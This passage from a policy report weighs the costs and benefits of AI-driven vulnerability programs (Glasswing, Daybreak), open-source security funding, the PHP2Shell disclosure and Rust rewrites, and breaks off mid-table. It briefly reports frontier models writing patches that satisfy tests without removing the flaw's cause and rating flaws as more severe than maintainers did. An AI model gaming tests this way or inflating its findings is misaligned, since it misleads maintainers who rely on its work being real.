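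Mozilla had the clearest success. While testing Mythos Preview, it found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But it fixed all 271 flaws, and it did not have to wait for anyone else because it writes the browser, approves the patches and sends out the updates.

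Outsiders can follow the process in more detail only for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces a suspected flaw, judges its severity and writes to the maintainer. Some maintainers ask to receive everything unchecked. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint in a public ledger. It adds the details once the period of secrecy ends, and anyone can then check that they match the fingerprint. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave on its public dashboard for November 2, along with the ledger's own count of fixes:

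| Stage | Flaws | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also counts flaws that were already known and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these went out directly and may include false alarms |
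| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched upstream | 629 | The maintainer released a fix, which users may not have installed |
| Listed as fixed in the ledger | 217 | A subset of the 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has become the main critic of these results. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in early September. About 10% had reached the ledger, and Anthropic listed 202 (0.8% of all findings) as fixed. Garrity's November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 fixes and called the record a staggering failure. Another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but were not listed as fixed in the ledger.

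The two sides agree almost exactly on how many flaws maintainers received (217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083) but differ on how many were fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that the individual numbers were right but that VulnCheck had chosen the less favorable one. The dashboard counts a fix as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The ledger lists a flaw's details only when its secrecy period ends, which may explain much of the gap.

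The choice matters most for the trend. Garrity stressed that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months while adding nearly 12,000 findings. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. That pace is still slow, but it is nearly 14 times the one Garrity cited.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but nobody has examined most of those 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities. Looking at reporting and patching separately is more informative. Anthropic had reported about 13% of its candidates to maintainers, who had patched about 12% of what they received. Most of the drop-off before reporting comes from a shortage of people to check findings, as Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges. Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports they received, so they had at least seen most of the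 problems.

VulnCheck's criticism is weaker on duplicates. Garrity treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The 18 flaws that Garrity identified in September are better evidence of delay, because someone had patched them before Anthropic reported them.

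The criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic's figure that 94.2% were real flaws covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Curl has been examined unusually closely, so other projects may have more flaws left to find. Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

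Anthropic did not respond to Poireault before publication, but it had already answered part of the criticism. In May it gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the normal 90-day limit, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the community receiving the reports was already overloaded. The 90-day limit has since passed for the early reports. On May 23, the security mailing list Openwall (2026) reproduced dashboard figures showing 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would have remained unpatched after five months. The true share could be somewhat different, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

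The partners may have fixed many more flaws themselves. KIberblick points out that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, Anthropic's count does not include the fix. The evidence for such fixes is indirect. Anthropic's May update noted that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI, a research group, also found a spike in published flaws from 21 major organizations, several of them Glasswing partners. It attributes some of the rise to easier discovery, but the data do not show how much of that came from Mythos and how much from public models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it would not document. Anthropic says that details would help attackers before users had updated. That is a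 sound reason to keep individual flaws secret, but it does not prevent partners from publishing how many they have fixed.

One comparison in the May update suggests that owning the code matters more than early access to the best model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Anthropic's Claude Security product. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that the stronger Mythos models and other Claude models had found for them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the businesses fixing their own code. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but that alone would not easily explain the gap.

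Some patches also don't work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few patches passed. The models often closed one route and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases cannot give a failure rate for ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. But these failures show why a person who knows the code still has to review each patch, and the open-source projects lack reviewers.

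The harm that the fixed flaws would have caused is also uncertain. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity takes this as evidence against the more alarming claims about Mythos. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to estimate how often attackers would have found the same flaws on their own.

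### What a billion dollars in credits costs

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, reaches more organizations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using it in September. The program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive work. OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, a separate effort for open-source projects.

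OpenAI's $1 billion commitment of September 3 is aimed at defenders with small budgets. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists essential services, governments, banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers as priorities, along with a pilot for local water systems. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants recipients to use the support within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes the entire sum as credits, but the announcement also counted other kinds of help, so it is unclear how much of the sum is credits.

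The real cost of credits can be below their list price, depending on who receives them and how they use them. Suppose a developer gives a water utility $100,000 in credits, and serving the utility's requests takes $40,000 of computing (both figures invented). If the utility would otherwise have bought nothing, the real cost is $40,000. If it would have bought the same service anyway, the credits transfer $100,000 from the developer to the utility and add no security. If the data centers are full and the utility's requests displace another customer's, the real cost is the value of that customer's work, which may be close to the list price. Credits the utility never uses cost almost nothing.

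The last case is a serious possibility for Daybreak. If $1 billion in credits were spread evenly over 2,000 organizations, each would have $500,000 to use in six months. A large bank could easily use that much, but a town water department with one computer technician probably could not, because the technician would run out of time long before using all the credits.

For organizations that use the models seriously, labor may well cost more than model use. OpenAI needed a large staff for its own security sprint, even with free use of its models. Glasswing's partners also have to check findings, write or review patches, test them and ship them. The $100 million does not include this work.

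The published figures are not enough to calculate the cost per confirmed flaw. Dividing the full $100 million in Glasswing credits by the partners' first 10,000 serious flaws gives $10,000 each, while using the October figure of 100,000 flaws gives $1,000. Neither ratio is reliable. Anthropic announced the maximum credits, not the amount partners used. Partners may also have paid for further use at $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, and the ratios leave out staff time. Most importantly, the ratios cover only the cost of finding flaws, which protects nobody until the flaws are fixed.

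Checking reports costs little by comparison. Assuming each of the 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers took four hours to assess at $100 an hour, the total would be about $2 million. But few people know the code well enough to assess the reports, and credits for more model use do not increase their number.

### Does the help go to those who need it least?

The first Glasswing partners included several of the world's richest companies, which have some of the best security teams. Lohn observes that large firms can already pay for constant protection, which suggests that additional money would improve security more elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to defend themselves. When a developer chooses who gets access, it can also favor well-connected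 organizations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

The objection is right about the subsidy. Microsoft and Apple could have paid for their own use, so giving them credits probably added little security. The objection is less convincing about access. A hospital could do little with a list of flaws in its operating system, browser or firewall software, because it does not write that software. The supplier can fix each flaw once for every customer. Anthropic selected its June partners partly for this reason, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

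The hospital gets that benefit only if it installs the updates. A supplier that issues five times as many patches gives its customers five times as many to test and schedule. If the hospital still takes 30 days to install them, it spends those days exposed to more published flaws. Its risk could rise for a while, even though the software will be safer once it is updated. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its May update and advises organizations to test and install patches faster, which is easier for a well-staffed bank than for a rural hospital.

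Early access for suppliers helps poorly defended organizations, but later and less than it helps organizations that update quickly. Newer programs are meant to narrow this gap. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October, provides models and also sends engineers to work on site. For a critical organization with weak security, the engineers are probably more valuable than the models.

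### The five estimates

These estimates are for a program the size of Glasswing, with about 200 organizations over one year. Most are based on judgment, and they are meant for comparison with the other four interventions.

| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $250 million | $100 million to $500 million | Assumed, apart from the announced credits and donations |
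| Delay (D) | 4 months | 1 to 8 months | Inferred from patching times |
| Share addressed (s) | 10% | 3% to 20% | Inferred from loss and ransomware data |
| Reduction achieved (r) | 3% | 1% to 10% | Assumed, with one measured component |
| Substitution (σ) | 50% | 30% to 80% | Assumed |

The cost consists of $50 million for computing (half the list price of the credits), the $4 million in donations, and $200 million for staff. The staff figure assumes that each organization commits the equivalent of five engineers for a year at $200,000 each. A program that used all of Daybreak's $1 billion would cost several times more.

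The delay allows two weeks for writing a patch and the rest for finding and checking vulnerabilities and installing the fix. Mozilla was faster, and many open-source projects have been much slower.

A share of 10% is a compromise between the Sophos data, in which 29% of ransomware incidents began with a software flaw, and the FBI's loss figures, which include a lot of fraud and imply a lower share.

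The reduction, r, is the product of the share of flaws the program finds, the share of those that are fixed, and the share of at-risk users who install the fix before an attack. We assume that the program finds 20% of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used and that half of at-risk users install a fix in time. If defenders fix 12% of what the program finds, which is the rate measured for open-source reports, r is 1.2%. If partners fix 50% of the flaws in their own products, r is 5%. The central estimate lies between these, and a published count of partners' fixes would improve it more than any other data point. We assume 50% substitution because attackers who lose a flaw can still buy stolen passwords.

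Defenders would later have made most of the same fixes with public models, so it is fairly generous to assume that the benefit of early access lasts one year. With that assumption and baseline harm of $100 billion a year, the central estimates imply that the program averts $150 million in harm, less than it costs. Anthropic suggests in its launch announcement that cybercrime might cost the world about $500 billion a year. With that baseline, the program would avert $750 million, three times its cost, but only $300 million if partners fix flaws no more often than open-source maintainers do.

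## Paying to find and fix flaws in open-source software

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing. A funder who wants to raise that share can pay for the work that follows discovery, including checking reports, writing and reviewing patches, and preparing users for a release.

### Why shared code lacks money

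Suppose a flaw in an open-source library costs each of the 100,000 companies that use it an average of $10 a year, and a maintainer could fix it with $5,000 of work (invented figures). The fix would save them $1 million a year in total, 200 times its cost. Yet a company that paid for it alone would spend $5,000 to save $10 a year, so each has reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Many companies also don't know which libraries they rely on. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform that hosts much of the world's open-source code, reports in *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) that the average program running in the cloud has more than 500 dependencies, which are pieces of outside software it needs to work. Unpaid volunteers maintain many of them. GitHub says a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a small logging library, taught everyone how widely one neglected project could cause problems.

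Fixing a flaw in widely used open-source software is unusually valuable. By some estimates, the open-source programming language PHP runs more than 70% of all websites (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). One correct patch to PHP can protect every site that installs it, and the patch costs the same to write whether it is for a thousand sites or a hundred million.

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small team that mixes volunteers with contractors paid by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is therefore only partly right that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time, which is the reason it gives for companies to contribute both money and people. Additional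 money for PHP would add to a team that already has paid members, while at many smaller libraries it would pay someone for the first time.

### What the funds pay for

The main funds pay for different kinds of work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder of open-source software, paid the security firm Quarkslab to search PHP's code for flaws in a 2024 audit. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, pays for staff. Its grant established the PHP Foundation's security team and later added a developer on a short-term basis (Barron 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). That developer works on reported weaknesses that PHP's policy does not count as vulnerabilities. Fixing them makes the language sturdier and prevents repeat reports.

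GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which began in November 2024, gives smaller sums to many more projects. It pays maintainers to attend a three-week security program, and GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) says the fund links payment directly to verified security outcomes. In its fourth round, the fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects with 71 maintainers, according to a summary on the website Plushcap. That is about $10,000 per project, enough for 100 hours of work at $100 an hour. The fund had by then supported 188 projects.

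Ten thousand dollars can pay for a maintainer to learn how to handle reports and to set up automatic checks, but it cannot pay anyone to handle reports for a year. GitHub has since promised another $5.5 million (*Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*), but this includes credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which cannot pay for reviewers' time. SecurityBrief reports that GitHub also offers free tools to more than 280,000 maintainers.

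None of this establishes how much security improves per dollar spent. In the fourth round of GitHub's fund, 92% of projects turned on key security features, such as scanning for leaked passwords and a private channel for reporting flaws. Those are sensible steps, but there was no comparison group to show how many projects would have taken them without the funding. A project can also turn on every recommended feature and still contain a severe flaw.

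*O$$ security* (Messieh, 2024), a proof-of-concept study from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, took up the question more directly. It looked for a correlation at scale between projects' funding and their security practices. Even a strong correlation could not settle whether money improves security. Well-known projects attract both donors and skilled contributors, so they might have had good practices without the donations. If a fund selects well-run projects, funded projects will also look better even if the money changes nothing. And a study of practices doesn't measure losses. A fund that can't support every qualified applicant could get much better evidence by choosing among them by lottery, then comparing how quickly the winners and losers fixed serious flaws over the next year.

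### A person still has to read each report

AI has changed what is worth funding. Paying for an audit made sense when finding flaws took months of expert labor. Now AI developers provide free scans, and maintainers receive more findings than they can read.

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now gets roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Poireault that the problem had shifted in spring 2026 from worthless reports to a flood of relevant ones. Reports to QEMU, a program that imitates one computer inside another, also began to climb around March. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026), by a QEMU developer, describes one account that filed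 120 plausible issues within minutes, and a report of nearly 4,000 words whose importance only a specialist could judge.

Between July 1 and mid-October, Daubois and colleagues at PHP published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports, about seven for each published flaw, because they were duplicates, did not reproduce or were not vulnerabilities. Daubois writes that a model-generated crash report that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

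GitHub and Microsoft tested one remedy in a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which paid staff checked an AI model's findings before they reached maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks averaged about two days per project.

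By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of those fixes in official releases. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, before any repair. At 30 minutes each, 99 reports take about 50 hours to read. Even 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, and maintainers would still have had to fix the real flaws among them.

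The checks were also cheap. If all seven researchers spent two days on each of the six projects, they worked 84 person-days in total. At $100 an hour, their time cost about $67,000, or roughly $1,200 for each of the 55 fixes. If only one researcher spent two days on each project, each fix cost about $175. Neither estimate includes computing, the removal of duplicates or the maintainers' work.

The pilot's 56% fix rate is higher than Glasswing's 12% partly because the two programs count different things. Only 14% of the pilot's reports had led to a released fix, which is the only kind users can install. The six projects also came from GitHub's fund, so their maintainers had already received money and training. The pilot is good evidence that checked reports with proposed fixes save maintainers time, but weaker evidence that an average project would fix half of what it received.

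Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. It sends model-generated reports to projects that opt in, without human review first (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Reports no longer wait for outside reviewers, who had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and are instead checked by the maintainers, who know the code best.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the reports are real. At 45 minutes per report, a maintainer spends about 48 minutes for each real flaw if 94% of reports are real, the rate among the Glasswing findings that outside firms reviewed. That rises to at least 1.7 hours at the rate curl's maintainer found, at most 15 real flaws in 34 reports, and to 7.5 hours if only one report in ten is real. A well-staffed project might accept any of these times to hear about flaws sooner, but even 1.7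 hours could use up the evening a lone volunteer had set aside for writing the patch, so it matters a great deal that maintainers can choose.

OpenAI's program for open-source projects is closer to the pilot. *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced in June that security engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them and then help with the patches. The program's best-known case involved PHP.

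### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, let an outsider run their own commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how they worked. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a specific moment left behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier visitor's request, and the next request could then use that memory. Both flaws were in code that nearly every request passes through.

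| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer paid by the PHP Foundation notices the first signs of the memory-limit problem while fixing an issue from the Quarkslab audit |
| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins to audit PHP under Patch the Planet |
| August 11 | Calif reports a way to run commands on a server, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying cause |
| August 24 | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
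| October 17 | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | The flaws' catalog numbers start to circulate online, two days before the planned release |
| October 21 | PHP releases four corrected versions |
| November 19 | News of seven more critical flaws, including one that an incomplete PHP2Shell fix had left open |

The publicly funded audit led to the discovery of the problem in 2024, but the developers, who worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix. Some of the fixes they designed would have broken existing programs, some would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. Nobody had yet found a practical attack, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. The effort stalled and restarted for months, and the PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure of both the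 decision process and resources.

Money could have fixed only half of that problem. Another specialist might have finished a design sooner, but the team also needed a way to choose between imperfect designs. It has since started to let a majority decide. A funder that pays for an audit could require, at almost no extra cost, that someone have the authority to settle such disputes.

The reports of August 2026 proved that an attack was possible, which ended the dispute about priorities. From August 11, the PHP Foundation's security staff put the problem first, and eventually they worked through weekends and around the clock. The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. It was asking for donations at the time, but the claim is believable because volunteers with other jobs can rarely work full time for ten weeks.

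It is less clear how much the AI models contributed. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the find among the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. But according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. If so, a skilled attacker could have bought access to the same models, and the maintainers were right to hurry.

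#### Ten weeks of preparation and a leak

The release came 71 days after the first August report. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the process OpenAI has since developed from the experience. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. Second, they warn selected organizations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies and the makers of web filters. Third, they warn governments, and fourth, a wider group of distributors and operators. Fifth, after the release, everyone helps users install the fix. Maintainers have the final say over who hears first.

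Early warnings let companies protect websites that have not updated yet. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* account of October 21 says that Cloudflare, Wiz and others prepared protections before the disclosure. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) says that CrowdSec's filter was working 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's fix came out. CrowdSec sells such filters, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

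Each warning also adds a chance of a leak. If every organization that knows about a flaw has an independent 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), telling 10 organizations carries about a 10% risk, while telling 50 carries about 40%. In the PHP case, the flaw stayed secret for most of the ten weeks but leaked at the end. Britain's NCSC and the European Union's cyber agency advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites shut down before a patch was available. The business they lost is part of the response's cost, even though no fund paid for it.

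Attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to October 17, three days before the catalog numbers spread. Someone could have passed on the details earlier, or an attacker could have found it independently.

After ten weeks of work by several well-equipped teams, the final patch for PHP2Shell was also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the seven critical flaws PHP fixed in November came from that incomplete fix. Budgets for fixes should therefore include money for a second round.

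#### How quickly sites updated

*php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes a team that updated more than 300 websites within 24 hours. The team already had a list of the PHP version on each server and had automated the upgrade. An organization without such a list would have had to spend the first day making one.

Many servers could not simply be updated. The *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* from Censys, a company that scans the internet, notes that PHP 8.1 and older have no official patched release. PHP's developers published minimal source code changes for three older versions, but operators have to build PHP from source to use them, and those who know how are less likely to be running an old version. OpenAI has asked for ideas on how to fix versions that no longer receive security updates, and has suggested permanent internet-wide scanning that would warn a site's owner or patch the system directly.

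Censys counts a server as patched on the day a scan first finds it running a corrected version. Repeated scans of this kind could measure the last part of r, the share of users who install a fix in time, which is currently assumed. The results would need some care, because different companies' counts of exposed PHP servers do not match (Lake 2026, *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else*).

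The early damage seems to have been limited. Over the first five days, CrowdSec saw 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws. Toward the end, about 130 new addresses appeared each day, and that number was not rising. CrowdSec said this was not mass exploitation and that no public exploit yet worked reliably against a standard PHP setup. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the release, but attempting a break-in is much easier than succeeding. A capable attacker could still get in. Deniz mentions a researcher who took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, then published the method.

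The fund-backed response may have prevented a catastrophe, though the flaws were hard to exploit and web filters blocked some of the attempts. How much loss it averted depends on what attackers would have done with an unpatched PHP over the following year, as more of them learned to use AI models.

### Does pooling reports make fixes cheaper?

Several groups have tried to organize the flood of reports. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and coordinates the patches. It is intended to cover open-source software and American critical infrastructure companies, and to involve the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In June, the security company Chainguard unveiled Athena, and the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, announced Akrites.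 Poireault describes both as attempts to help maintainers fix flaws faster, partly with AI.

One reason for pooling is that it spares maintainers from reading duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May that its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If ten companies each reported the same 100 flaws to a project, and each report took 45 minutes to read, the maintainers would spend 750 hours reading them, compared with 75 hours if a clearinghouse merged the duplicates first.

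Pooling reports doesn't change how long the flaws take to fix. If each patch takes 10 hours to write, review and test, the maintainers need another 1,000 hours, so pooling cuts their total from 1,750 hours to 1,075, or by 39%. The saving for society is smaller because the clearinghouse's staff must spend time merging the reports. Pooling helps most where duplicates are common and patches are easy. For a flaw like the one in PHP's memory management, which needed months of argument and ten weeks of intense work, reading reports adds little to the total time.

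A clearinghouse could save more if it also supplied people to write patches. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of information security, says banks have approached the company with flaws they found with AI but are not equipped to fix. Forwarding those findings to a volunteer would only shift the work of fixing the flaws to that volunteer.

Duplicate reports of a flaw can be useful. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported versions of the same PHP problem, and together their reports showed how dangerous it was. A clearinghouse that merges reports should tell the maintainer how many people found the flaw and keep any new attack method that a duplicate describes.

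If unpatched flaws are collected in one place, one break-in could expose all of them. People who find flaws may also hesitate to send their best discoveries to a program that involves a defense department, which could use some of them for attack. Several competing clearinghouses would recreate part of the duplication they were meant to remove, and Poireault counts at least five major initiatives announced within about two months.

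One of the five, Project Lightwell, avoids the free-rider problem by selling the work. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion behind it to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Everyone else benefits only if the fixes also go back into the public version of the code.

### The five estimates

These estimates are for a fund that supports 100 widely used open-source projects for one year and pays for checked reports and maintainers' time.

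| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $60 million | $30 million to $150 million | Assumed |
| Delay (D) | 6 months | 2 to 24 months | Inferred from the PHP case |
| Share addressed (s) | 3% | 1% to 8% | Assumed |
| Reduction achieved (r) | 5% | 1% to 12% | Assumed, with one measured component |
| Substitution (σ) | 50% | 30% to 80% | Assumed |

The cost is $40 million for two full-time security developers per project, at $200,000 each, plus $20 million for scans, outside checks, audits and coordination. Like the estimate for early access, this leaves out the time users spend on updates, which could be worth more than the fund. If a million website owners each spent half an hour on one update, and their time was worth $100 an hour, that update would cost them $50 million.

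The delay includes two or three months to prepare a difficult fix, as with PHP, with the remaining time for hiring people and getting the fix installed. Developers who already know the code could be faster. The upper end of the range is based on the roughly two years between the first signs of the PHP problem and its repair.

The share of losses addressed is lower than the 10% used for early access because the fund covers only open-source code. It is based on a guess that about 30% of the losses in that 10% involve flaws in the 100 projects. A study that traced costly break-ins to particular libraries would provide a better figure.

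The reduction uses the same assumptions as early access about how many flaws the program finds and how many users install a fix in time. It also assumes that maintainers fix half of the flaws, which the GitHub and Microsoft pilot supports, though only for six selected projects. If they fixed 12%, as in Glasswing, r would again be 1.2%. Substitution is the same as for early access.

If baseline harm is $100 billion a year and the benefit lasts one year, the central estimates imply that the fund averts $75 million in harm, slightly more than it costs. A 12% fix rate would reduce that to only $18 million. If baseline harm is $500 billion a year and the fix rate stays at the central estimate, the fund averts $375 million, about six times its cost.

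Preventing a single rare attack could matter as much as all of this. If the $100 billion covers only ordinary losses, and the fund also lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack through shared code by one percentage point, it averts another $100 million in losses a year on average. PHP2Shell makes such an attack easier to imagine, but one near miss is weak evidence of how often they will happen.

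## Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages

A patch, like the one for PHP2Shell, removes only the mistakes its writer knows about, and the same program may contain dozens of similar ones. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language can remove nearly all of its memory errors, including those nobody has found yet.

### What a memory error is

Suppose a program in the older language C sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next byte records whether that user is an administrator (zero for no, anything else for yes). The name Margaret fills the eight bytes exactly. If someone types Margaret1 and the programmer forgot to check the length, the program copies all nine characters, and the last one overwrites the administrator byte, making the user an administrator. Real attacks often overwrite something more useful, such as the address of the next instruction, which can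 let the attacker take over the program.

In Rust, a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) is normally stored with its length, and the program checks that length before writing. Trying to write a ninth character into eight bytes produces an error or stops the program. A crash can still interrupt a service, but the administrator byte does not change.

A program can also release a piece of memory and keep using it after it holds other data. One of the two PHP flaws worked this way. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the ownership rules. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, who found that a large percentage of the bugs on one list were of this type or closely related.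 The creator preferred compiler errors to a style guide programmers must remember.

If a C program writes to buffers in 500 places, its programmers have to get the length right every time, and a patch corrects only one of those places. If they rewrite the program in Rust, the language enforces buffer limits everywhere except in blocks of code marked "unsafe". Programmers need such blocks to work with hardware or call C code, but reviewers can at least use the label to find them.

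### The Great Refactor

Rewriting used to cost too much for most projects. In *The Great Refactor*, published by the US think tank Institute for Progress in August 2025, Bradley and Sastry write that even a moderately sized C program would typically have taken Rust experts several person-years to rewrite. They argue that AI has changed this and propose using it to move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. They would prioritize widely used libraries with few maintainers, especially those that read files or handle network traffic.

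A new nonprofit with a fixed lifespan, called a focused research organization, would do the work. The government would provide $50 million to $75 million over five years, and technology companies would contribute 30% to 40% of the total. The budget is just under $100 million:

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations | $69.9 million |
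| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance, legal work and other administration | $8.25 million |
| AI models | $5 million |
| Outside attack tests and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

Most of the money pays for people, but the 15 Rust engineers could not carefully read all 100 million lines in five years. Each would have to read more than 5,000 lines every working day. The plan therefore depends on automated checks, with people examining the parts those checks cannot settle.

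#### The $2 billion estimate

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that 70% of flaws are memory errors, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million in losses, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Removing one memory error in advance therefore saves an expected $24,000 in losses (0.5% of $4.8 million) and $3,000 in repairs, or $27,000 altogether.

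They do not give the number of flaws, but it can be calculated from the other figures. At $27,000 per memory error, savings of $2 billion imply about 74,000 memory errors. If those are 70% of all flaws, the code contains about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. Attackers would have exploited about 370 of the memory errors.

The total is proportional to the number of flaws, so this unstated figure matters as much as any of the published ones. Attackers' behavior and users' adoption also matter a great deal, while the cost of repairs hardly does:

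| Assumption changed | Savings |
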